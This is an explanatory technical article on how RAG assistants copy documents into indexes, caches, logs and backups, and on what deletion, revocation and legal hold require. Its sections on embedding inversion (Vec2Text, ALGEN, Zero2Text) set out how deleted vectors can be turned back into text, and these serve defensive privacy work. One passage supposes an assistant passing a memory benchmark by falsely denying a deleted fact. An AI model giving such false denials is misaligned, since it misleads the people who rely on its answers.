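# Deletion and revocation guarantees for AI assistants built on search indexes

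## How an assistant built on a search index copies a document

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document collection and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which uses them to answer a question. Companies and public bodies use RAG for assistants that answer from material absent from the model's training data, such as contracts, mail, wikis and personnel files. Such an assistant usually searches an index rather than the originals. The index is a separate store of copies prepared in advance. Each answer can leave further copies in caches, chat histories and logs.

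The original stays in the source system, which is the file store, mailbox or website that also holds the document's permissions. People delete documents there or withdraw a colleague's access, and sometimes a lawsuit requires them to keep a document they would otherwise have deleted. These changes don't affect the copies until some process applies them there. A deletion or revocation guarantee is an operator's promise about which copies that process reaches and how soon. Many operators also have a legal duty to erase data, since Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased.

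### From file to answer

Suppose the head of personnel at a building firm saves a two-page memo in the firm's file store. It states that Joan Pike, who runs the harbour site, goes on sick leave on 1 June for a back operation, and that Martin Kerr will stand in for her. Four people have permission to read it.

A connector, a program that reads the file store for the assistant, finds the memo the next time it checks for files. It fetches the text, metadata such as the title, and the access-control list (ACL), which records who may read the document. Microsoft describes the same three parts for every item in the index of its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. It also offers "federated" connectors, which fetch data live when someone asks a question. These don't need a copy in the index, but the answer can still be saved in a chat history or a log.

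Software then cuts the memo into chunks, short passages that the system can index and retrieve separately. Germany's data protection authorities describe two ways of cutting in their guidance on RAG, the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025). The simple method cuts after a fixed number of characters, which can split a thought in two. The other uses a language model to look for breaks in meaning. Neighbouring chunks often overlap, so if the sentence about the operation falls in an overlap, the index holds it twice.

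An embedding model computes an embedding for each chunk, which is a list of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning, so that similar texts lie close together. A common measure of closeness between a question's embedding q and a chunk's embedding c is cosine similarity, q·c / (‖q‖ ‖c‖), which approaches 1 as the two point in the same direction. The database stores each embedding with the chunk text or a link to it. It also keeps a vector index, a data structure that quickly finds the closest stored embeddings without comparing the question with every chunk. One common kind, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), links each embedding to its near neighbours in a layered graph. The memo therefore leaves traces outside its own entries, because embeddings from other documents now link to its embeddings. Deleting an entry from such a graph often only marks it as deleted.

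A director with permission to read the memo asks the assistant, "Who will run the harbour site in June?" The same embedding model turns the question into a vector, and the search component (the retriever) finds the nearest chunks that the director is allowed to read. The system pastes them into the prompt, and the model answers that Martin Kerr will run the site because Joan Pike is away for a back operation. The Datenschutzkonferenz points out that the system builds this extended prompt anew for each question and that the prompt does not change the model. An operator can locate and delete individual entries in the database, but nobody can do this with facts in a model's weights, the numbers set during training.

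Copying continues after the assistant answers. A response cache may store the answer and reuse it when someone asks the same or a similar question. The director's chat history keeps the exchange, and a log may keep the question together with the retrieved passages. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* explains that language models do not themselves retain past conversations, so many assistants have an additional memory module that stores them. The model writes new text from old in this module, such as a summary of the day and, a week later, a profile entry based on that summary. A nightly backup job copies everything.

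### Where the memo now lies

| Place | What lies there | What ties it to the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Source system | The memo, earlier versions, perhaps a copy in the recycle bin | The file's own identifier |
| Connector's working cache | Extracted text from before the chunking | The file's address |
| Chunk text | Five passages, with the title and a copy of the ACL | A source identifier on each chunk |
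| Embeddings | Five lists of numbers | The chunk's record |
| Index graph | Links between the memo's chunks and those of other documents | Internal entry numbers |
| Summaries and extracted facts | "Pike on leave from 1 June" | A record of what the model read, if the system keeps one |
| Response cache | The director's question and the answer | Chunk identifiers, if the cache stores them |
| Chat history and assistant memory | The exchange, and later notes based on it | The director's account and the date |
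| Logs | Question, retrieved passages, full prompt, sometimes the question's embedding | A request number |
| Test sets and superseded indexes | Chunks copied for evaluation or left from an older embedding model | Often nothing |
| Backups | Everything above, as it stood that night | The backup's date |
| Model weights | Possibly the fact itself, if someone trained a model on the memo or the logs | Nothing addressable |

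Operators easily overlook some of these places. An older Microsoft post on its Azure search service describes a cache of processed documents that sits in a separate storage account, outside the index. *Information Leaked to Vector Store*, from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, classifies embeddings, prompt logs and caches as derived data that can expose the original.

How hard a copy is to delete depends largely on the right-hand column. LangChain, a software library for building such assistants, keeps a record for each chunk with a hash of its content, the time it was written and a source identifier. The memo's five chunks share that identifier, so one instruction can find them all. But the link between a chunk and its source breaks easily. *The Third Copy*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, gives the example of a document split into ten chunks. The operator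 re-embedded two under new identifiers after a model upgrade and copied one into a test index, so a delete by the old identifiers removes about seven.

Text that a model wrote is harder still to trace, because it carries no identifier unless the system records its origin. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) defines precisely what a deletion includes in that case. It distinguishes source objects, which the system received, from derived objects, which the system produced. For a set Φ of objects to be forgotten, the lineage closure Cl(Φ) contains the objects in Φ and everything derived from them, directly or indirectly. If the system cut chunk c from memo m, wrote answer a from c, and later wrote profile entry p from a, then Cl({m}) = {m, c, a, p}.

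The definition needs a rule for deciding which texts are the parents of a new text. Ameur and colleagues count everything in the model's context when it wrote the text. The memo is therefore a parent of any note written with it in context, even if the note repeats nothing from it. A less computationally demanding rule counts only the few passages most similar to the new text, but it can miss a copied detail. Under either rule, an e-mail in which Joan Pike told payroll about her operation is outside the closure, so deleting the memo does not delete the e-mail.

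Some RAG systems also build a graph of people, things and facts from the chunks. *Lightfoot* (Allu, 2026) lists what a deletion has to reach in one such system: the extracted facts and their cache, passages and name embeddings held in working memory, log lines that cite the document's chunks, and topic summaries that covered it. In that system, a cached extraction has to stay if a surviving document contains an identical passage. If a model has blended several documents into one description, it has to write the description again because one document's contribution can't be subtracted.

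### How a deletion at the source reaches the index

A connector can detect changes in the source system in three ways. The source system can send a notification when something changes. It can also keep a change feed, a running list of changes that the connector reads starting from a stored bookmark. Or the connector can fetch a complete list of what exists in the source system and compare it with the index.

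Notifications are quick, but one that arrives while the receiver is down can be lost. Microsoft describes combining the two methods, with the notification only prompting the connector to read the feed. For files, according to Microsoft's *driveItem* documentation, the feed flags each deleted item, and the connector should remove its own copy. The connector's bookmarks in the feed expire, and those for users and groups last seven days. Once a bookmark expires, the connector has to list everything again, and for files it also has to compare the new list with what it holds.

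A feed can also leave it unclear what happened to a document. Google's *REST Resource* page defines the "removed" flag in the Google Drive feed as covering both deletion and loss of access, so a connector cannot tell from that flag alone whether the memo was deleted or the connector's account lost permission to see it.

Comparing full lists works with any source that can produce a reliable list. Elastic's *Content syncs* and Microsoft's *Copilot connectors SDK best practices* both describe removing an indexed item if a full run does not find it in the source. The method uses a lot of resources, and it is dangerous if the list is incomplete. *Indexing modes*, from the workplace search company Glean, warns of a source that returns 12 of 10,000 pages because of a temporary error. If the connector treats that as a complete run, the system deletes the other 9,988 from the index.

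Because full crawls are resource-intensive, operators run a lighter sync between them that requests only items modified since the last run. This sync misses deletions. Suppose the connector runs at 2:00, someone edits the holiday policy at 2:10, and the head of personnel deletes a memo at 2:15. At 3:00, the connector requests every file modified after 2:00 and receives only the holiday policy, because the memo no longer exists and has no modification time to match.

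Let S be the set of documents now in the source, m(d) the modification time of document d, and t the time of the last run. The query returns {d ∈ S : m(d) > t}. It omits an unchanged document because m(d) ≤ t, and a deleted one because it is not in S. The connector cannot distinguish these cases from the query result alone. To identify deleted documents, it must compare the set of indexed documents with all of S.

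Microsoft's *Index data from Azure SQL Database* states that the search service "has no way to infer the presence of records that no longer exist". The usual workaround is a soft delete at the source, which marks a record as deleted but keeps its data in storage. The next sync detects the mark as a change and removes the index entry, after which the operator can permanently delete the record. Microsoft's *Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage* describes the limits of this method. The soft-delete policy has to be in force from the first run, or files deleted earlier stay in the index as orphans. With the storage service's built-in soft delete, marked files have to be kept for much longer than the interval between runs. The method does not work when one file produces many index entries, so the operator has to send the index an explicit delete request in that case.

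Some databases keep their own record of deleted rows, which avoids the workaround. Even then, clearing a whole table with a single truncate command leaves the index entries in place. LangChain can also leave deleted content in the index. Its three automatic clean-up modes all remove old versions of a changed document, but only the one named "full" removes the chunks of a document that has disappeared.

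How long the deleted memo stays in the index therefore depends on the route. Microsoft's database indexer runs no more often than every five minutes. Glean describes a common pattern of an incremental sync every 15 to 60 minutes and a full sync nightly or weekly, so a deleted document that only the full sync detects can stay in the index for a week. For its Copilot connectors, Microsoft encourages administrators to schedule either an incremental or a full crawl at intervals under 14 days. According to Microsoft's connector FAQ, however, incremental crawls leave deleted items in the index. Connectors that customers build themselves can report deletions during an incremental crawl, but with the others, deleted items stay until the next full crawl.

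### Deletion, revocation and legal hold

Deletion removes a document, while revocation withdraws a person's or system's permission to use a document that still exists. A legal hold is a duty to preserve material relevant to litigation or an investigation, which suspends its normal deletion. Each requires the same copies to be handled differently.

| Copy | Deletion | Revocation for one reader | Legal hold, where the copy is relevant |
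|---|---|---|---|
| Source document | Remove, with versions and recycle bin | Keep; change the ACL | Keep unaltered |
| Chunks, embeddings, index graph | Remove | Keep for other readers; update the copied ACL | Keep; search may skip them |
| Summaries and extracted facts | Remove, or write again without the memo | Hide from that reader | Keep the existing version |
| Response cache | Drop answers drawn from the memo | Stop serving them to that reader | Save before they expire |
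| Chat history and memory | Remove or redact | Decide whether old answers stay readable | Keep |
| Logs | Remove or redact | Restrict who can read them | Suspend routine deletion |
| Backups | Let them expire, or destroy their key | Leave; reapply current permissions after a restore | Suspend expiry |
| Model weights | Retrain without the data, or retire the model | No control per reader exists | Keep the version |

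*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents (2026)* describes a sequence that fits both deletion and revocation: identify the affected derivatives, invalidate them, remove cached versions that nobody has authority to keep, and rebuild the rest from authorised material. Revocation needs more care because most copies stay. If the director loses access to the memo, the chunks remain correct and useful for the three other readers, but the cached answer and the director's chat history still mention the operation.

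The firm can also revoke the assistant's own access. If it bars the connector from the personnel folder, the memo stays in the file store, but its chunks, embeddings and cached answers must be deleted because keeping them is no longer justified.

A legal hold can require a firm to keep material that someone has asked it to erase. Suppose Joan Pike asks the firm to erase the memo, and Martin Kerr then sues over his pay as her stand-in. The firm has to keep the memo, and perhaps the assistant's answers about it, until the hold ends. It can still stop the assistant from quoting the memo by moving the material to a restricted store and taking it out of search. The firm can't do this if the assistant's only tool is a delete command that wipes everything at once.

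### Three guarantees

An operator can promise three different things about the memo. Search exclusion means search no longer returns a deleted or forbidden record. Answer non-disclosure means the assistant no longer states the fact the record contained. Storage erasure means nobody can recover the data from disks, logs or backups.

None of them implies the others. A cached answer can disclose the operation after the memo has left the search results. The e-mail to payroll can disclose it after the firm has wiped every copy of the memo. A model instructed to avoid the subject may not mention it while the chunks remain searchable. *Always-On Agents (2026)*, a survey of assistants with long-term memory, also distinguishes deletion from decay, in which a system lowers the rank of old records. These records are still stored, and the right question will retrieve them.

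*Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for databases between logical, physical and semantic deletion. Logical deletion corresponds roughly to search exclusion, and physical deletion to storage erasure. Semantic deletion goes further than answer non-disclosure because it limits what anyone can still infer, including from the act of deleting. A log entry recording the removal of "Cover for J. Pike, medical leave" would fail that standard because a reader could learn of Pike's medical leave from the memo's title alone.

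The operator can check search exclusion fairly easily by looking up the memo's identifier in the index and running searches close to its wording under several accounts. The Copilot FAQ recommends an index browser for seeing whether an item is indexed. But a memo that doesn't appear in search results may still be stored. The threat model in *Ghost Vectors (2026)* includes an operator who assumes such a memo is gone, and an intruder who later reads the raw index file or a backup of it. *Ghost Echoes (2026)* likewise calls verification at the interface a weaker guarantee than the stricter readings of a right to deletion require.

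*HEAMS (2026)*, a benchmark for assistant memory, tests non-disclosure by asking a question after the deletion. A reply fails if it reveals the deleted value, even if it adds that the value has been deleted. Replying that the information is unavailable passes, and so does a flat denial, such as "no food allergies" where the deleted record named one. The test doesn't check whether replies are true, so an assistant could pass while falsely telling the director that Joan Pike has no leave planned.

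Ameur and colleagues define a test for storage erasure as a game. An adversary submits two texts of equal length, and the system stores one of them, chosen by a secret coin toss b. The adversary sees everything ever written to storage, including backups. After the system has forgotten the text, the adversary also receives the current encryption keys and makes a guess b′. The adversary's advantage is |2 Pr[b′ = b] − 1|, which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for certainty. A secure system keeps this advantage negligible for the text and everything derived from it. The guarantee does not cover what the model's weights already contain, the same information in other sources, or anything that someone copied out before the deletion request.

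Allu's criterion for the graph is easier to apply. If the collection D consists of the surviving documents A and the deleted documents B, then deleting B from the index of D should leave exactly the index that the system would build from A alone. An operator can produce both indexes and compare them, but this checks only the live index, not its backups.

Each guarantee also needs a time limit and a stated starting point. "Gone from search within 24 hours" is a weak promise if the 24 hours begin when the connector detects the deletion, since detection may take a week. A usable promise to exclude the memo from search would count from when the head of personnel deletes the file, and the operator could check it by comparing the index with the source each night. The limit for storage erasure cannot be shorter than the life of the oldest backup that holds the memo, unless the operator had encrypted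 the data and can make it unreadable by destroying the only key (cryptographic erasure).

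## What stays in storage after a delete

A delete command passes through several layers of software before it reaches the physical medium. The assistant's database keeps its index in files, the file system allocates disk space to those files, and the drive's controller determines where the bytes are physically stored. At each layer, deleting something usually means marking its space as free. The data stays until new data overwrites it, which may happen within a second or not for years. Researchers measured this persistence, called remanence, on drives and in ordinary databases long before companies built vector indexes.

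### Drives and ordinary databases

In 2003, MIT graduate students Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat published an early count of used disk drives that still held data. They had bought 158 drives for less than $1,000 from eBay and other sources. According to MIT News' *MIT researchers uncover mountains of private data on discarded computers*, 129 of the drives worked, and the previous owners had properly sanitised only 12. On 28 drives, the owners had made little or no attempt to erase anything. One of these had apparently come from a cash machine in Illinois and held a year of transactions. Other owners had formatted their drives, but the Windows format command only read each block to check that it still worked. One formatted drive contained more than 5,000 credit card numbers. CBS News reported that 69 drives had recoverable files and 49 had significant personal information.

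A magnetic drive writes new data on top of the old, so overwriting all of a file removes its old contents. A solid-state drive can't do this because it writes flash memory in pages but erases it only in larger blocks, typically of 64 to 256 pages. When software overwrites a file, the drive's controller writes the new version to empty pages, updates its internal map and leaves the old version in place until it erases the blocks that hold it.

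In 2011, Wei, Grupp and colleagues measured how much data survives erasure in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*. They filled drives with recognisable 88-byte patterns, applied an erasure method, then took the drives apart and read the chips directly with equipment that cost $1,000 to build. In a trial with 1,000 small files, the chips held up to 16 old copies of some files. None of the 13 published methods for overwriting a single file worked reliably. In its worst run, each method left between 4% and 75% of the file's contents on the solid-state drives. Built-in commands that erase the whole drive did better, but only four of the seven drives the researchers could check carried them out reliably, and one of the other three reported success while still holding all its data.

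Drives have changed since 2011, but flash memory still doesn't allow overwriting in place. An operator who rents cloud storage also can't take the drive apart to check what data remains.

Databases can also keep deleted records in their files. In *Threats to Privacy in the Forensic Analysis of Database Systems*, Stahlberg, Miklau and Levine (2007) loaded 12,500 records into each of five storage formats and made 50,000 random changes, 35% of them deletions. After every 100 changes, they searched the raw files with tools that bypassed the database. PostgreSQL had kept every deleted or superseded record. IBM's DB2 held 400 to 500 of them at any time, and MySQL's MyISAM format held none because it overwrote records on deletion. SQLite and InnoDB, another MySQL format, fell between PostgreSQL and MyISAM.

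Database administrators periodically run a clean-up command, often called vacuum. When Stahlberg and colleagues ran it every 5,000 changes, it cleared old records out of the database files, but in most of the systems it also released pages full of records into the disk's free space without overwriting them. SQLite's vacuum writes a new copy of the whole table and returns the old pages to the file system, so it leaves stray copies of live records as well as deleted ones. Those copies remain even if someone later deletes the live records.

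An ordinary database table can delete records securely with almost no loss of speed. Stahlberg and colleagues changed InnoDB so that it overwrote each record as it freed the space. Almost no deleted records remained in the files, and a run of 100,000 insertions and 100,000 deletions took 51.07 seconds on average, compared with 51.11 for the unmodified version. A vector index is harder to clean because its searches depend on the entries being removed.

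### Why vector indexes postpone removal

The bottom layer of an HNSW index contains every vector as a node, and each layer above contains fewer, with longer links between them. A search starts in the top layer and keeps moving to the neighbour closest to the question. When no neighbour is closer than the current node, the search drops a layer and continues. It reaches the right region of the bottom layer after comparing the question with only some of the vectors.

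Every node is therefore both a possible result and part of the route to other results. If the software simply removes a chunk of the memo about Joan Pike, searches that used to pass through it can stop in the wrong place, and some neighbours may become unreachable. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) describes a repair that keeps searches equivalent to those on the old graph by linking all the removed node's neighbours to one another. For m neighbours this takes up to m(m − 1)/2 links, or 496 for a node with 32. Repeated deletions would soon fill the index with links and slow every search, so practical systems use rules of thumb to choose which links to add.

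Most systems avoid the problem by soft-deleting. Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui (2025), in *How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?*, compared soft deletion with two methods that remove the vectors. They repeatedly deleted a batch of vectors from an HNSW index and inserted a new batch of the same size, keeping the index at 500,000 vectors. They measured accuracy as the share of queries for which the true nearest vector was among the ten results.

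| | Soft deletion | Physical deletion | Rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Marks the vector; searches drop marked results | Removes the vector and all links to it | Builds a new graph from the remaining vectors |
| Deletions per second | About 1 billion | At most about 1,000 | At most about 1,000, and far fewer in small batches |
| Accuracy after many rounds | Keeps falling | Falls, then levels off | Highest |
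| Memory use | Grows with each round | Constant | Constant |

Soft-deleting 100,000 vectors took about a ten-thousandth of a second, while physically deleting them took up to 100 seconds. A shop that replaces its whole catalogue every night would therefore choose soft deletion. Speed is a weaker reason to choose it when one person asks for one document to be deleted. Even at 100 deletions per second, a tenth of the best speed measured, physically removing the memo's five chunks would take a twentieth of a second. Rebuilding is inefficient for a small request because it takes about as long for one vector as for thousands.

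Yamashita and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing between the methods. The operator sets a minimum accuracy α and measures θ, the lowest accuracy that results from repeated physical deletion. If α < θ, physical deletion is good enough. Otherwise, the system soft-deletes for π rounds and then rebuilds, where π is the largest number of rounds after which accuracy is still at least α. In their test, α was 0.84, θ was 0.816, and they estimated π = 1, so the system had to rebuild after every round.

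The rule protects search quality but does not limit how long a deleted vector stays in storage. In an index that rarely changes, the next rebuild could be months away. An operator who wants erasure would have to add a deadline, so the system rebuilds when accuracy reaches α or when the oldest deletion mark reaches a certain age, whichever comes first.

Newer methods try to make removal fast enough that nobody has to postpone it. *MERIT* (2026) deletes vectors in place, both in HNSW and in Vamana, a single-layer graph. Its experiments measure deletion time and search quality as up to half of the vectors are deleted. But removing a vector from a graph in memory doesn't by itself remove it from the disk. The index file changes only when the software rewrites it. If the software writes a new file and discards the old one, the old vectors remain in free disk space, as the old pages did after a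 vacuum.

### Deleted vectors read back from files

*Ghost Vectors* tested what an intruder could read after a deletion. The study put 5,000 Wikipedia articles, each cut to 512 characters, into ChromaDB, FAISS and Weaviate, and selected 500 for deletion. It then bypassed the query interfaces and examined the stored indexes.

| System | What happens on deletion | How the researchers checked | What they found |
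|---|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB | It updates a metadata table in SQLite and leaves the index file unchanged | Read vectors through the underlying HNSW library | All 500, with cosine similarity to the originals above 0.999 |
| FAISS (IndexHNSWFlat) | The index type has no delete function and returns an error | Read every vector in the index | All 5,000, including the 500 |
| Weaviate 1.26.6 | Queries no longer return the record | Measured disk use | A rise from 52.5 to 55.4 MB; no vectors extracted |

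Only the ChromaDB test shows readable vectors remaining after a completed deletion. The FAISS test shows that, as expected, a vector stays in the index if nobody removes it. An operator using this index type has to hide deleted records with other code and rebuild the index to remove them.

The researchers inferred that deleted vectors persisted in Weaviate from a rise in disk size, because their tool couldn't read its storage format. The rise is consistent with permanent retention, but also with a database that first appends a deletion mark and then removes the vector in a later clean-up job, which the paper says some systems do. The paper classes the hosted service Pinecone as soft-deleting but leaves testing both Pinecone and Qdrant to future work. A customer choosing between such products needs to know what triggers the clean-up job, since a job that waits for a certain share of deleted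 vectors may never run on an index with few deletions.

The attack requires the raw files, so a colleague who can only type questions into the assistant can't carry it out. A database administrator could, and so could someone who finds a badly configured cloud folder.

Soft-deleted vectors also affect other people's searches. In a FAISS index of 1,000 vectors, with 50 marked as deleted, a search took as many distance calculations as before the deletion. In 95% of the searches, the results differed from those of an index without the 50 vectors. The researchers had placed these test questions very close to the deleted vectors, so results for ordinary questions would probably change less. They suggest that an outsider could detect soft deletion from timing, since true deletion made searches 4.3% faster, but that difference is 1.5 microseconds and would be very hard to detect across a network.

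### From a vector back to text

Embedding inversion reconstructs a text from the vector a model computed for it. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), which uses vectors of 768 numbers, traces the idea from early attacks that recovered an unordered set of words to later ones that train a language model to write the text.

*Ghost Vectors* uses one of these tools, Vec2Text. The tool writes a first guess at the text, embeds it with the model that produced the stolen vector, and passes the difference between the two vectors to a second model. That model writes a new guess whose embedding should be closer to the stolen vector, and the cycle repeats. In this study, a single correction achieved 98.4% of the quality of many corrections and took 30.7 milliseconds per record, so one graphics processor could process a million deleted records in under nine hours.

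The main measure of success is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. If that series has L words and the texts have m and n words, the usual score is 2L/(m + n). Suppose the memo says "Joan Pike goes on sick leave for a back operation" and the reconstruction is "John Pike is on leave for a knee operation". They share six words in order, so the score is 12/19, or 0.63, although the first name and the operation are wrong. The study therefore also counts recovered names and other details.

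| Deleted texts | ROUGE-L | Details recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 500 Wikipedia articles | 0.207 | Not given |
| 98 Wikipedia biographies of living people | 0.185 | 25.5% of personal names, 46.4% of places |
| 1,000 synthetic clinical notes | 0.085 | 49.9% of surnames, 28.0% of diagnoses, no birth dates |
| 1,000 synthetic patient histories | 0.290 | All age and gender markers |
| Real intensive-care notes | 0.005 | Not given |
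| Texts embedded with an OpenAI model | 0.020 | Not given |

The ROUGE-L scores look stronger than they are, because even a useless vector scores above zero. When the researchers added enough random noise to the Wikipedia vectors to erase all trace of the original, Vec2Text still scored about 0.073. It writes fluent, generic English whatever it receives, and generic English shares some words with almost any article. The 0.207 for deleted articles should therefore be compared with 0.073, a gain of 0.134.

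The paper instead compares it with a score of 0.000 for encrypted vectors. But encrypted vectors carry no more information than pure noise, so the drop from 0.073 to 0.000 presumably comes from how the software handles the encrypted bytes. Other results also shrink when measured from the noise floor. The paper reports that compressing the vectors to one bit per number preserves 59% of reconstruction quality, but measured this way the figure is only about 37%.

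The surnames are better evidence than the 73.4% result for gender, since guessing between two values would often be right. As a control, the researchers ran Vec2Text on 200 vectors of pure noise. It produced a personal name in 42% of cases, but none matched a patient's surname, so the 49.9% surname result came from the deleted vectors. However, a program had generated the notes in a regular form, which made the attack easier, and the researchers treat the result as an approximate upper bound for structured clinical text.

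The attack failed almost completely on real clinical notes, because they were full of physicians' shorthand and the corrector had learned from text like Wikipedia's. After the researchers retrained it on 43,324 medical examples and some of the real notes, the score rose to 0.077, and a broader search for the best wording raised it to 0.232. An organisation therefore can't rely on specialist jargon to protect its text for long, because an attacker with similar documents can train on them.

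The score for OpenAI embeddings was likewise low because the researchers used a corrector built for a different embedding model. This undermines the paper's claim that an attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim used. The paper supports that claim by showing that three other embedding models also rate the reconstructions as similar to the originals. But all those reconstructions came from vectors of the model the corrector was built for. When the vectors came from another model, the attack scored 0.020.

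Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted Vec2Text to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Ignoring capitalization and spacing, they recovered 47.4% of short health-related instructions exactly, and 24.5% of general instructions. Each category had 800 samples of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of one sentence of the memo. A chunk is usually several times longer, which makes it harder to recover word for word. Elaasar and Lopes caution that their figures don't measure how often sensitive details can be recovered. Even so, their results mean that 0.020 can't be taken as a sign that commercial embeddings are safe.

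Attackers also need less preparation now. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, a 2025 method that trains a text generator on the embeddings from the attacker's own model. It then uses a small sample of texts embedded by both models to fit a matrix that approximately translates the victim's embeddings into the attacker's. Zero2Text, a 2026 method, needs no training and no leaked examples. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker submits them to the victim's embedding model and uses the results to improve both the translation and the next proposals.

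All the attacks in that overview need access to the embedding model or a set of texts with their embeddings. Anyone can buy access to a commercial model, so this requirement protects only operators who keep their model private. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds an attack that combines several related vectors instead of treating each one alone. The memo's five overlapping chunks would be well suited to this attack.

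Disguising the vectors does little against someone who holds the files. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) explains that multiplying them all by a secret number fails because the attacker can scale every vector back to length 1. A secret rotation preserves all the distances that search needs, and in *Ghost Vectors* it reduced the attack's score to the noise floor. But the server has to store the rotation matrix, and when the researchers reversed the rotation, the score returned to 0.215. An attacker with a few known texts could probably estimate the rotation anyway, since ALGEN's translation matrix is the same kind of matrix. Random noise can't be reversed this way, but the smallest amount tested cut the share of correct search results to 55.8%.

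An attacker can identify people in deleted photographs without inverting the embeddings. The researchers compared deleted face embeddings with labelled ones still in the index and identified the right person in 99% of cases.

### The text beside the vector

*Ghost Vectors* assumes that the intruder can't reach the original text. This needs checking, because many systems store a chunk's text beside its embedding. If the deleted chunk's text is still readable, an intruder can learn about Joan Pike's operation without inverting the embedding, and the study's recovery rates are all underestimates.

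The study doesn't test this, but its description of ChromaDB gives reason for concern. ChromaDB records deletions in an SQLite table, and according to the paper, SQLite's ordinary delete command marks rows as free without erasing their bytes. Any text stored in such a file would remain until new rows overwrote it, and even then part of it might survive. Stahlberg and colleagues observed the same behaviour in SQLite 3.2.2, but that version is about twenty years old and a current one may run with different settings, so their result doesn't establish what happens to a deleted chunk today.

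An operator can test for surviving text without special equipment. It can index a document that contains an invented phrase, such as "violet harbour 7193", delete the document and then search every raw file and backup for the phrase. A match proves that text survived, but the search can miss surviving text that the software has compressed or split across pages. The operator can also look for the embedding by searching for the exact bytes of its first few numbers.

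### Destroying the key instead of the data

Cryptographic erasure doesn't require finding every copy of the data. If the software encrypted the data before writing it, destroying the key makes every remnant on the drive and in every backup unreadable at once. *ErasuCrypto* (2017) explains why this suits solid-state drives: the controller doesn't have to move valid pages out of blocks and then erase the whole blocks, which takes time and wears out the drive.

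The current US guidance is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which the standards agency NIST published as SP 800-88 Revision 2. It refers readers to outside standards for the details of most erasure techniques but expands its own advice on cryptographic erasure. According to NIST (2025), the additions cover more types of key, require the destruction of keys by a recognised "zeroization" method, and clarify when an organisation may use keys managed outside the storage device. BitRaser, a vendor of erasure software, points out that cryptographic erasure is acceptable only if all the sensitive data on the medium was encrypted.

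*Ghost Vectors* proposes a deletion method for vector databases called epoch key rotation. Each user has a current key. When a user requests deletion, the system encrypts their vectors with AES-256, a standard cipher, and destroys the key. It then creates a new key for the user's later records and signs a statement that the rotation took place. Rotation took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors, compared with 2.25 seconds to rebuild the index, and afterwards Vec2Text recovered no personal details. The encrypted vectors stayed in the graph as noise, and the share of correct search results fell to 90.4%, so the index still needed a clean-up.

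The paper rejects rebuilding the index because an intruder who copied it beforehand can still read the copy, so its comparison gives rebuilding the same recovery score as soft deletion, 0.207. But the key-rotation system leaves the vectors readable until the user requests deletion, so an intruder who copied them before the rotation can still read them too. The paper lists this as a limitation but still gives rotation a score of 0.000. Both methods fail against an intruder who arrives before the deletion and succeed against one who arrives afterwards and finds only the new index.

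Encrypting a vector at the moment of deletion and throwing away the key amounts to overwriting it with random bytes, which the operator could do without a key. Rotation therefore has the same weaknesses as overwriting. On a solid-state drive, the encrypted version goes to a new page and the readable one stays in the old page for a time. Backups made before the deletion also still contain the readable vector. This is why the condition about encrypting all the data matters, since destroying a key makes only the copies encrypted with it unreadable.

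A key for each user also suits some services better than others. It works for a personal assistant whose user wants to erase everything. The building firm wants to erase only one memo about Joan Pike and Martin Kerr, which the head of personnel saved. Destroying the head of personnel's key would make many other documents unreadable too. Stahlberg and colleagues argue that keys have to match the units that people delete, but they warn that a key for every record is hard to manage and slows reading.

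The keys leave remnants too. *Ghost Vectors* warns that if an operator stores them in SQLite and deletes them with the ordinary command, an intruder may find them in the file's free pages and decrypt everything. The paper doesn't measure how often this would work, but it recommends using a separate key service or a hardware module. Wei and colleagues were sceptical even of hardware. After finding faulty erase commands, they saw no reason to assume that manufacturers had implemented key deletion correctly, and they couldn't verify it by taking a drive apart. The signed statement in epoch key rotation proves that the operator declared a rotation, but it doesn't prove that every copy of the key is gone.

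### Encrypting before the first write

A deletion can reach old backups only if the operator encrypts the vectors before they are first written to disk. Encryption conflicts with search because a good cipher turns similar vectors into unrelated strings of bytes. The system therefore has to decrypt the vectors before it can find the one closest to a question.

A database can keep decrypted vectors in memory only. In this design, each document has its own key, and the disk holds only encrypted chunks, vectors and graph links. When the database starts, it decrypts them into memory and searches there. To delete a document, the operator removes its nodes from the graph in memory and destroys its key. Destroying the key makes the encrypted copies on the drive and in every backup unreadable at the same time. Restoring a backup made before the deletion doesn't bring the document back, because its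 key no longer exists.

The system decrypts each vector once at start-up rather than at every search, which avoids much of the slow reading that worried Stahlberg and colleagues. In *Ghost Vectors*, encrypting 500 vectors with separate keys took 8 milliseconds, and decryption with the same cipher takes about as long. At that rate, decrypting a million vectors would take about 16 seconds. Memory is the larger problem. A vector of 768 four-byte numbers takes 3,072 bytes, so a million take about 3 GB and a hundred million about 307 GB, before counting the graph's links. Very large indexes therefore often stay on disk, where the system would have to decrypt vectors during each search. *Ghost Vectors* suggests moving both decryption and search into the drive's own processor, but its prototype runs in ordinary software.

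Readable data can still leave memory. An operating system short of memory may write part of the data to disk, and a crash report or a snapshot of a running virtual machine can contain all of it. The operator has to switch these features off or encrypt their output. An administrator with full control of the machine can read the vectors and the keys while the system runs, and a later deletion does not remove any copies that person has made.

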